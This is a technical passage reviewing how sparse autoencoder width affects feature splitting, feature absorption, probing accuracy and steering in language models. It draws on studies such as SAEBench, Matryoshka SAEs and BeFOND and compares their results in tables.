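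Some of the added latents did not come from splitting. The two larger SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to earthquakes. These examples show that larger SAEs contain both split latents and new ones, but not how common each kind is.

### New concepts or old ones recombined?

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, estimated what share of a larger SAE's latents are new by moving latents from one SAE to another. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each pair of SAEs, they matched every latent in the larger one to the latent in the smaller one with the most similar direction, and counted the larger SAE's latent as new if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7. About 35% of latents were new by this standard, and the rest resembled latents in the smaller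 SAE.

They tested whether the standard was meaningful by adding each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE individually to the 768-latent SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error.

| Latents in the larger SAE | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 657 new latents | 628 | 29 |
| 879 similar latents | 281 | 598 |

Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually worsens reconstruction if the smaller SAE already has a similar latent, because the same information is then added twice. Adding a latent with no close match nearly always improves reconstruction. One such latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.35.

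Adding all 657 new latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The full step from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced error by 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the gain. The comparison is approximate, because adding latents without removing any also increases the number active on each token.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of the same width as a control and found that 94% of the latents had a close match. Differences between training runs can therefore make about 6% of latents look new, far fewer than the 35% found across widths. They also interpolated smoothly between Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, although they had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4.

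The similar latents mostly reduce the number of latents active per token. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in a smaller SAE with their counterparts from a larger one, this number almost always fell. Bussmann and Leask built dictionaries from the new latents of several SAEs, leaving out the similar ones. One with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but these dictionaries used many more latents per token. One with about 10,500 latents averaged 110 active latents per token, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary SAE.

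A wide dictionary can use fewer latents per token by combining concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A wider SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The nine latents contain no more information than the six, but if the number of active latents is fixed, using one for the blue square instead of two allows another latent to be active, which reduces the reconstruction error.

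To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

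The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE. Replacing them with their closest matches from that SAE and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder made its reconstructions only slightly worse. A much narrower dictionary can therefore describe much of what the wide one contains.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide SAE's directions, so the latents are not simply sums of a few general parts. Similarity between directions also doesn't prove that a latent is a combination. The language model might represent Einstein as a separate concept, with a direction near the one for scientists because both make similar next words likely.

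Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, and recommend trying several widths for each task. Their largest SAE had fewer than 100,000 latents, so the shares of new and similar latents may differ at a million or more. The coverage results on Claude suggest that new concepts keep appearing at those widths, though each is rarer than the last.

### Feature absorption

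Splitting spreads a concept across several latents, but a researcher can still find the concept by looking at all of them. Feature absorption is more troublesome because the general latent still seems to have a clear meaning but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation vector directly, to recognise each letter in Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope SAEs.

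In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appears to represent words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are on S-words with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81. But latent 6510 doesn't fire on the word "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it appears to represent the word "short" in its various forms.

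Latent 1085 also encodes that the word starts with S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for S over other letters changed far more than when they zeroed any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part of latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

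Absorption makes the SAE sparser without increasing its error. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, s for "starts with S" and w for the word itself. The SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the latents that fire | s and w | (s + w)/√2 |
| Their values | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
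| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of values (L1 penalty before weighting) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one, so a penalty on either favours it. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of the k latents, which can then reduce the error elsewhere.

The reduction in active latents depends on one concept implying the other. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment with four concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that the second concept, present in 5% of cases, appeared only with the first, present in 25%. The first concept's latent stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, and the second concept's latent came to encode both directions. This lowers the average number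 of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 and keeps the reconstruction perfect.

This also explains why wider dictionaries should have more absorption. An SAE without a latent for "short" has nothing to absorb the first letter into, so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on that word. As the dictionary widens, rarer words get their own latents, and each of these can absorb part of a general concept, so the general latents have more exceptions.

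Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. It was more common in the wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, including TopK SAEs.

They were careful not to count ordinary splitting as absorption. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l. A classifier using both did much better than one using either alone, so they treated the two as a split and looked only for words that both latents missed. They then counted a case only if a single other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. Their absorption rates are probably too low, because this method excludes cases where the general latent still fires weakly or where several specific latents absorb the feature together.

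### Absorption across widths in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, relaxed that rule and measured absorption alongside seven other properties.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the subject model predicts text from reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | How well an explanation of a latent predicts when it fires |
| Sparse probing | How well one, two or five latents predict a labelled concept |
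| Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter concept sits in latents other than its main ones |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city or person but leave others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on the wrong cue, such as gender when predicting a profession |
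| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class affects only that class's classifier |

They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with 20 to about 1,000 active at a time. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

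They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. This makes comparisons between kinds of SAE fair, but the widest ones were probably furthest from convergence.

SAEBench's absorption score for a word is

A / (A + M)

M is how far the main latents for the letter move the reconstruction along the probe's direction, and A is how far other latents move it in that direction. If the main latent for S contributes 2 and other latents contribute 3, the score is 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6. A word scores zero if the main latents account for everything the probe detects. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

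Absorption increased with width in all seven kinds of SAE, clearly in six and slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also increased in the Gemma Scope SAEs on both sizes of Gemma 2, so the trend continues up to a million latents. Keeping more latents active reduces absorption.

These scores cover only first letters. Karvonen and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "India" implies "Asia". The argument from sparsity applies equally to those cases, but nobody has measured absorption across widths for them. Spelling may be an extreme example, because thousands of words share each first letter and many of those words have their own latents.

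### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE makes absorption more expensive by training several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains them all. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested dictionaries:

loss = sum over m of ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone.

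In the earlier example, suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", whose latent appears only in the full dictionary. If the general latent stays off on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1, because only the part for the word itself is missing. The full dictionary can reach zero error either way, so absorption now adds 1 to the total loss, and training favors keeping the general latent active on "short".

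The protection works only between dictionaries, so absorption carries no extra penalty when the general and the specific latent first appear in the same nested dictionary. This may be one reason Matryoshka SAEs still show slightly more absorption as they widen.

The disadvantage of Matryoshka SAEs is that the full dictionary often has to use two latents where an ordinary SAE would use one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation vector. The early latents also have to work both as a small dictionary and as part of a large one. In SAEBench, with fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven kinds at preserving the subject model's predictions. SAEs using TopK or BatchTopK, a variant that sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, did best. The differences between most kinds shrank at 100 to 500 active latents.

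Despite worse reconstruction, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores and led on five of the eight tests in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents. Above 200, they often lost this advantage. Anyone choosing between SAEs of the same width by reconstruction alone would therefore tend to reject the kind whose general latents are most reliable.

### Are latents in wider dictionaries easier to explain?

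Gao and colleagues tested explanations made of short word patterns called n-grams. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a program that starts with passages on which a latent fires. The program cuts each passage down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced by any other token, and collects the resulting patterns into an explanation.

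A good explanation needs both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the explanation's matches on which the latent fires, and recall is the share of the latent's firings that the explanation matches. In GPT-2 small, one latent's explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had only 0.06 and 0.05.

On GPT-2 small, latents were generally easier to explain in this way when the dictionary was wider and fewer latents were active. The exception was an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512. Many of its latents fire very often, so a pattern that matches nearly everything explains them.

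Gao and colleagues also replaced the latents' actual values with values predicted from the n-gram explanations, decoded them and ran GPT-2 small on the reconstruction. The model predicted text better when the explanations came from wider and sparser SAEs. This is stronger evidence than an average over latents, because a latent that fires often affects the result more.

N-grams can capture only simple patterns, so they easily describe a latent for the word "short" but not one for sarcasm. If widening the autoencoder makes word-specific latents fire in place of general ones in some cases, n-gram explanations will improve partly because of absorption.

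Explanations written by a language model can describe more abstract concepts, but results on how their scores change with width are less consistent. Gao and colleagues scored these explanations for 400 randomly chosen latents from each of their GPT-2 small SAEs and found no clear trend with width or sparsity. In SAEBench, scores generally rose with width for every kind of SAE and also rose in Gemma Scope SAEs up to a million latents. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but width had little effect on interpretability scores.

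Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the tests. SAEBench samples 1,000 live latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini writes an explanation of each latent, then predicts which of 14 new passages activate it. The passages are in random order and include two of those that activate the latent most strongly, two others that activate it, and ten chosen at random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

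This kind of test can favour narrow latents. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier method gave a high score to the explanation that it fires on every use of "stop". If 10 of 100 uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "can't", that explanation has perfect recall but 10% precision. Ten random passages will seldom contain "stop", so they rarely expose the mistake. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

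The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that widening an autoencoder makes a typical latent harder to understand. Only some tests show that it makes latents easier to understand, and some of the measured improvement may come from explanations that are too broad.

### How the average can rise while general concepts get harder to find

An interpretability score averages over latents and gives each the same weight, however often it fires. Wide dictionaries contain many latents for rare and specific things. These latents tend to have simple explanations, so they can raise the average even if the general latents score worse.

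Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 general latents with an average explanation score of 0.80. A wider one has 1,000 general latents scoring 0.75 and 15,000 specific latents scoring 0.90. Its average is higher, at 0.89, although its general latents are harder to explain. If the general latents account for 80% of all firings, the wider dictionary's average weighted by firings is only 0.78. Someone interpreting the latents active on a token would then find them slightly less clear in the wider dictionary than in the narrower one.

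The score can also miss absorption completely, because it measures whether the explanation predicts when the latent fires, not whether the latent fires on every case of the concept. "Starts with S" remains a good explanation of latent 6510 even though the latent doesn't fire on "short", because most passages contain other words starting with S. As more words get their own latents, the explanation can stay just as convincing while the original latent covers less and less of the concept.

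This matters most when missing a case has serious consequences. A latent that seems to represent deception might fire on most examples that researchers check but stay off for a particular kind of lie that has its own latent. Researchers would not find this gap by reading the general latent's explanation and its strongest examples. They would need labelled examples of deception on which the latent fails to fire, or a search through the more specific latents that fire in its place.

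## Do wider dictionaries make better probes?

Widening a dictionary hardly changes how well its latents detect labelled concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, making standard SAEs 32 times as wide raised the accuracy of single-latent probes by about 0.6 percentage points. In Gemma Scope, accuracy fell with width when few latents were active and rose slightly when many were. A linear probe on the raw activations usually beats a probe on SAE latents.

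### How a sparse probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a text is about basketball. A sparse probe takes five steps:

1. Run the subject model on labelled texts and collect its activation vectors, either from the last token or from all of them.
2. Pass the vectors through the SAE's encoder to get the latents' values.
3. Compare each latent's average value on basketball texts with its average on other texts, and keep the one or few latents with the largest differences.
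4. Fit a logistic classifier to those latents.
5. Test the classifier on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

With a single latent of value z, the classifier gives the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + b))

and training only has to find w and b. If w = 2 and b = −5, a latent value of 6 gives a probability of 0.999, and a value of 0.5 gives 0.018.

The obvious alternative is a linear probe on the raw activations, which is the same kind of classifier but has a weight for every number in the activation vector (2,304 on Gemma 2 2B). The SAE computes its latents from that same vector and can't add information, so their only possible advantage is making the information easier to learn from. If one latent matches the concept, training has to find one weight and a bias instead of 2,305 numbers, which should help most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

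A wide dictionary weakens this advantage because the researcher also has to pick the right latent from more candidates. If every latent fired at random on half of all texts, about one in 1,024 would perfectly match the labels of ten training examples by chance. A dictionary of 16,384 latents would contain about 16 such matches, and a dictionary of a million would contain about 1,000. Real latents fire much less often, so chance matches are rarer, but the number of candidates still grows with width.

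### Early tests against a weak baseline

The first evidence favoured wide dictionaries. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. For each task, they fitted a separate logistic classifier to each latent and recorded the lowest loss. On GPT-2 small, this loss generally fell as the dictionary widened. As the number of active latents grew, the loss fell at first but had risen again by 512 active latents, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens.

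This test may favour wide dictionaries in two ways. It takes the best result over all latents, so a wider dictionary has more chances to succeed. The classifiers also use each latent's value before TopK sets most values to zero, so a latent could score well even if TopK would often have zeroed it.

The baseline was the best single dimension of the residual stream. Its loss on GPT-4 was 0.600, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50% every time on a balanced task. SAEs with 128,000, one million and 16 million latents all beat the baseline. But if the model spreads each concept over many dimensions, as superposition implies, no single dimension should detect a concept well. The result therefore shows that latents line up with concepts better than single dimensions do, but not that they beat a linear probe, which can combine all the dimensions.

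SAEBench found less benefit from width. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 tasks, which included recognising professions in biographies, programming languages in code and topics in news stories. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. Scores varied little across all widths, sparsity levels and kinds of SAE. All the SAEs clearly beat a baseline that used the same number of raw activation values, which scored 0.65 on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

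Probing performance did not track reconstruction quality across kinds of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs probed best at 40 to 200 active latents, although they preserved the model's predictions less well than TopK SAEs did. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, the best single-latent scores came from ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents, even though ReLU SAEs were the worst of the seven kinds at preserving the model's predictions.

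### Against probes on raw activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". They used Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and took activations only from the last token of each text. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

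The team first tried every available SAE on that layer. Averaged over tasks, sparsity levels and probe sizes, narrower SAEs did only slightly better. SAEs with more active latents did clearly better, as did probes that read more latents. For most of the later tests, the team therefore used the SAEs with the largest number of active latents at three widths (16,000, 131,000 and one million) and built probes from 16 or 128 latents.

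A practitioner doesn't know in advance which method will work best on a new task. To imitate this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task and only then measured it on test data. They did this once with five standard methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and once with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

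SAE probes might still have been useful where ordinary probes struggle, so the team tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | SAE widths | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million | No meaningful gain from adding them |
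| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | 16,000 | Worse than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts in another language or with other changes, on 8 tasks | 131,000 | Worse than logistic regression |

The team repeated the first three conditions on Llama-3.1 8B with an SAE of about 128,000 latents and again found no benefit. These tests are strong evidence against replacing linear probes with SAE probes, but they provide little evidence about width, because the first two conditions pool three widths and the other two use one width each. The evidence on width comes mainly from the initial survey.

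A very specific latent can look like a nearly perfect detector of a concept until it is tested on shifted data, such as text in another language. In one case, a latent for living rooms in an SAE with 131,000 latents had an AUC of at least 0.99 on English sentences. On French translations, its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Wider dictionaries have more of these specific latents, so they could be more prone to such failures, though a test at one width can't confirm this.

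### Why an earlier result looked better

A 2024 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported more encouraging results. Probes trained on SAE latents to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons sometimes did slightly better than probes trained on raw activations. The training data for some of the SAEs included extra biology text to improve their biology latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain Anthropic's result. The SAE probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so they could detect a concept that appeared only once. The raw-activation probes likewise took the highest value of each component of the activation vector. Taking the maximum suits latents, which tend to have a meaning of their own, but not individual components of the residual stream.

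To check this, they ran both approaches on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard probes on 2.2% of tasks. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they added a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Most of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text, which a linear probe can also do.

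Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tested whether probes for harmful intent in user prompts still work on prompts unlike those they trained on, as any safety monitor would need to. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They mainly compared SAEs with linear probes, rather than SAEs of different widths, so their result doesn't rule out that a wider dictionary would do better. But the almost flat trend on Gemma 2 9B gives little reason to expect width alone to close the gap.

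### Accuracy from 16,000 to a million latents

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures by width, using the same 113 tasks and Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the accuracy of single-latent probes, with the average number of active latents in brackets.

| Latents | Very sparse | Moderately sparse | Least sparse available |
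|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 73.4% (22) | 76.3% (82) | 77.3% (445) |
| 65,000 | 73.6% (21) | 76.5% (72) | 77.9% (297) |
| 131,000 | 72.8% (20) | 75.5% (67) | 78.1% (264) |
| 262,000 | 72.4% (21) | 75.1% (67) | 77.3% (243) |
| 524,000 | 71.3% (22) | 75.2% (65) | 77.4% (227) |
| 1 million | 70.3% (19) | 75.3% (73) | 77.9% (207) |

With about 20 active latents, the widest SAE (one million latents) is 3 points less accurate than the narrowest (16,000 latents). With about 70, it is about 0.8 points less accurate after adjusting for the small difference in sparsity. With about 200, it is one point more accurate than the narrowest, whose accuracy at that sparsity is 76.9% when interpolated between the 16,000-latent SAEs.

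Feature absorption could explain this pattern, since it is more common in wide dictionaries and in those with few active latents. However, each figure in the table comes from a single SAE, and the widest SAEs were furthest from convergence, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The gain at 200 active latents also disappears when the probe can read five latents instead of one. The million-latent SAE then scores 81.0%, compared with about 81.4% for an SAE with 16,000 latents at the same sparsity. Width may help a single latent match a concept more closely, but a few latents of a narrow SAE may together give the probe just as much information.

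Sparsity affects single-latent probing accuracy more than width does. With 16,000 latents, going from 22 to 445 active latents raises accuracy by almost 4 points. With a million latents, going from 19 to 207 raises it by more than 7 points. The number of active latents is therefore the first thing to check when choosing a Gemma Scope SAE for probing.

### Better reconstruction without better probing

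In the same collection, widening improves reconstruction but not single-latent probing. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider Gemma Scope SAEs consistently preserved the subject model's predictions better, including on the layer in the table. *The Geometric Wall* fitted width exponents for Gemma 2 2B without a floor, and under those exponents, going from 16,000 to 262,000 latents reduces reconstruction error by 28 to 47%. In the table, the same widening lowers single-latent accuracy by about a point at the two sparser settings and leaves it unchanged at the least sparse one.

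Changes in SAE design also show a gap between reconstruction and probing. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs had generally improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but probing scores rose only slightly with publication date, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

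One likely reason is that the two measures depend on different latents. Reconstruction error covers the whole activation, so adding thousands of latents for rare concepts can lower it. A test on sentiment or programming languages depends on a handful of latents for common concepts, which a dictionary of 16,000 latents probably already has. Widening the dictionary further can then do little to improve the test result, and it may split those latents or make them fail to fire on some examples of their concept.

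### Can better training make width pay off?

Vafaii and colleagues argue that standard SAEs waste their extra latents because of how they choose active latents and learn directions. A standard encoder scores each latent by its own fixed projection of the activation vector, so if two latents point in similar directions, an input that contains only one of their concepts can activate both.

Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It starts with an estimate of how likely each latent is to be present and revises the estimates over several steps. As one latent accounts for part of the input, the estimates for overlapping latents fall. BeFOND also scales the dictionary's training updates to compensate for rare concepts, whose latents otherwise get few updates and learn slowly. This should matter most in wide dictionaries, whose extra latents are mostly for rare concepts.

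The team trained BeFOND and two standard kinds of SAE on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first table gives the accuracy of single-latent probes on the 113 tasks.

| Latents | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 76.7% | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| 65,000 | 77.0% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| 131,000 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| 524,000 | 77.3% | 77.4% | 78.9% |

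The second gives disentanglement scores from RAVEL, the fact-editing test in SAEBench. Each score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

| Latents | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| 65,000 | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| 131,000 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| 524,000 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.827 |

Widening the dictionary 32-fold raised BeFOND's probing accuracy by 1.8 points, three times the gain for standard SAEs. BeFOND's disentanglement score rose by 0.041, compared with 0.019 for BatchTopK and 0.012 for Matryoshka. Accuracy typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between training runs, so BeFOND's gain is well above that range and the gain for standard SAEs is only slightly above it. Another method, like BeFOND, revised its estimates step by step, but it learned its dictionary with an ordinary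 optimiser. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1% as the dictionary widened, so step-by-step revision alone doesn't explain BeFOND's improvement.

The advantage is less clear on other measures. With five latents per probe, BatchTopK scored 81.4% at every width and BeFOND rose only from 81.2% to 81.7%. On single-latent AUC, BeFOND was behind BatchTopK at the three smaller widths and barely ahead at 524,000 latents. The fully trained Gemma Scope SAEs are also a stronger baseline than SAEs trained on 50 million tokens. The best of them matched or beat BeFOND at 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and their highest accuracy at any width was 78.1%, within a point of BeFOND's best. BeFOND used far less training data, but its training took 12 to 14 times as long per token as BatchTopK's.

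Some of the trend may also come from settings that changed with width. BeFOND's training settings differed between widths, especially at 524,000 latents. For BatchTopK, the researchers picked the sparsity that probed best at each width, which rose from 400 to 800 active latents. The Matryoshka SAEs give a cleaner comparison, because those with 16,000, 131,000 and 524,000 latents all had a target of 200 active latents for probing. Their accuracy rose by 0.6 points, so the small gain for standard SAEs doesn't depend on letting more latents fire.

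### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

All these tests start from a concept that someone has already named and labelled. A linear probe can find only what its labels describe. The best argument for SAEs is that they don't need labels, so researchers can look through the latents and may find concepts they hadn't thought to test for.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in a million-latent SAE that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. They compared it with CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and its activations often didn't match the labels. Many of the mismatched sentences, such as "He will can go", were in fact ungrammatical. When the team had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them.

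On the sentences with wrong labels, this one latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was more accurate than a linear probe on raw activations. This is probably because a classifier with many weights can learn the mistakes in its training labels much more easily than a classifier with one latent. But the linear probe could also have revealed the wrong labels, because the researchers found similar errors when they looked at the sentences where it most confidently disagreed with the labels.

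SAEs can also separate several things that a linear probe would mix into one direction. When the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the strongest latents fired mainly on punctuation. This led the team to discover that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Again, they could get the same clue from a linear probe by running it over millions of tokens of other text and seeing where it fired most. The SAE made the clue easier to find, partly because websites already publish explanations of many Gemma Scope latents.

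This use is a better reason to widen a dictionary than accuracy on known concepts. Anthropic's wider SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for rarer concepts, and an unexpected concept may well be rare. Tests with labels would miss most of that benefit because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, they examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. The CoLA latent came from one of the widest SAEs available, but one example can't show that a narrower dictionary would have lacked it.

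Even then, researchers may need the SAE only for discovery. Once they have found a concept through a latent, they can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, which will probably detect the concept more reliably than the latent does. Researchers could measure how much width helps with discovery by planting hidden flaws in a set of texts and counting how many flaws people find in a fixed time with dictionaries of different widths.

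## Do wider dictionaries make steering work better?

No published law relates steering success to dictionary width, and the few experiments that vary width have had mixed results. In most kinds of SAE, widening the dictionary makes it harder to remove a concept by switching off a fixed number of latents. On a vision model, a fourfold increase in width made almost no difference to steering. The largest reported improvements in steering come from choosing latents more carefully, and no study has tested whether width makes that choice easier or harder.

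### How steering with a latent works

Suppose a researcher wants a model to talk about baseball. The simplest method is to find a latent that seems to represent baseball, take its decoder direction d and add a multiple of it to the activation vector x while the model writes:

x′ = x + αd

Here α is the steering strength. The alternative is clamping, which Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it in three steps:

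1. Run the SAE on x and record its error, x − x̂.
2. Set the chosen latent to the value α and leave the others unchanged.
3. Decode the result and add the error back.

The other latents cancel out, which leaves x′ = x + (α − z)d, where z is the latent's value before the change. In the earlier example, x was (4, 3, 2), and latent 2 had direction (0, 0, 1) and value 2. Clamping that value to 5 gives x′ = (4, 3, 5).

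Step 3 adds the reconstruction error back, so the error that the scaling laws describe cancels out and does no extra damage. A wider dictionary can therefore improve this kind of steering only by providing a better direction or, with clamping, a better measurement of how strongly the concept is already present.

Steering can also damage the text, so a score has to cover more than the intended effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had a language model grade each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

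score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean is zero if any grade is zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 have the same ordinary mean as grades of 2, 1 and 1, but their harmonic means are 0 and 1.2. A response that repeats "baseball" endlessly therefore gets no credit for mentioning it.

The score depends heavily on the steering strength, α. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made responses follow the instruction less well. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept grade also fell once α passed a certain point. They tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and measured the score on the other half.

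### Why width could help or hurt

A wider dictionary has latents for rarer and more specific concepts. Anthropic's smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco latent, and the largest had eleven in its place. With the largest, a researcher who wants the model to mention one part of the city may find a direction that adds little else to the output. But steering towards the city as a whole may require finding several of the eleven and setting a strength for each.

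Choosing a latent to steer with also takes more work in a wider dictionary. If testing a latent takes one run of the model, testing 1,048,576 latents takes 64 times as many runs as testing 16,384. Explanations of the latents help less with the choice when many of them are similar.

### Editing latents in SAEBench

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) includes four tests that change latents and measure the result. Two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, measure the effect on a classifier, so the subject model doesn't generate any text.

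One version of spurious correlation removal starts with biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A linear classifier trained on them learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers find the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, set 20 of them to zero and test the profession classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

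(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on profession. If zeroing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the best is 90%, the score is 0.5.

As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, this score fell for most kinds of SAE but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. One possible reason for the fall is that zeroing 20 latents removes a smaller share of a wider dictionary. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents while zeroing between 5 and 500 latents. Most kinds still did worse at the larger width. ReLU SAEs improved, but they had the lowest scores to begin with.

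This check leaves some doubt because each comparison zeroed the same number of latents at both widths. If a concept splits into four latents when the dictionary becomes four times as wide, it would be fairer to compare zeroing 5 latents in the narrow SAE with zeroing 20 in the wide one. The wide SAE might then remove the concept as cleanly as the narrow one, although a person would have more latents to check.

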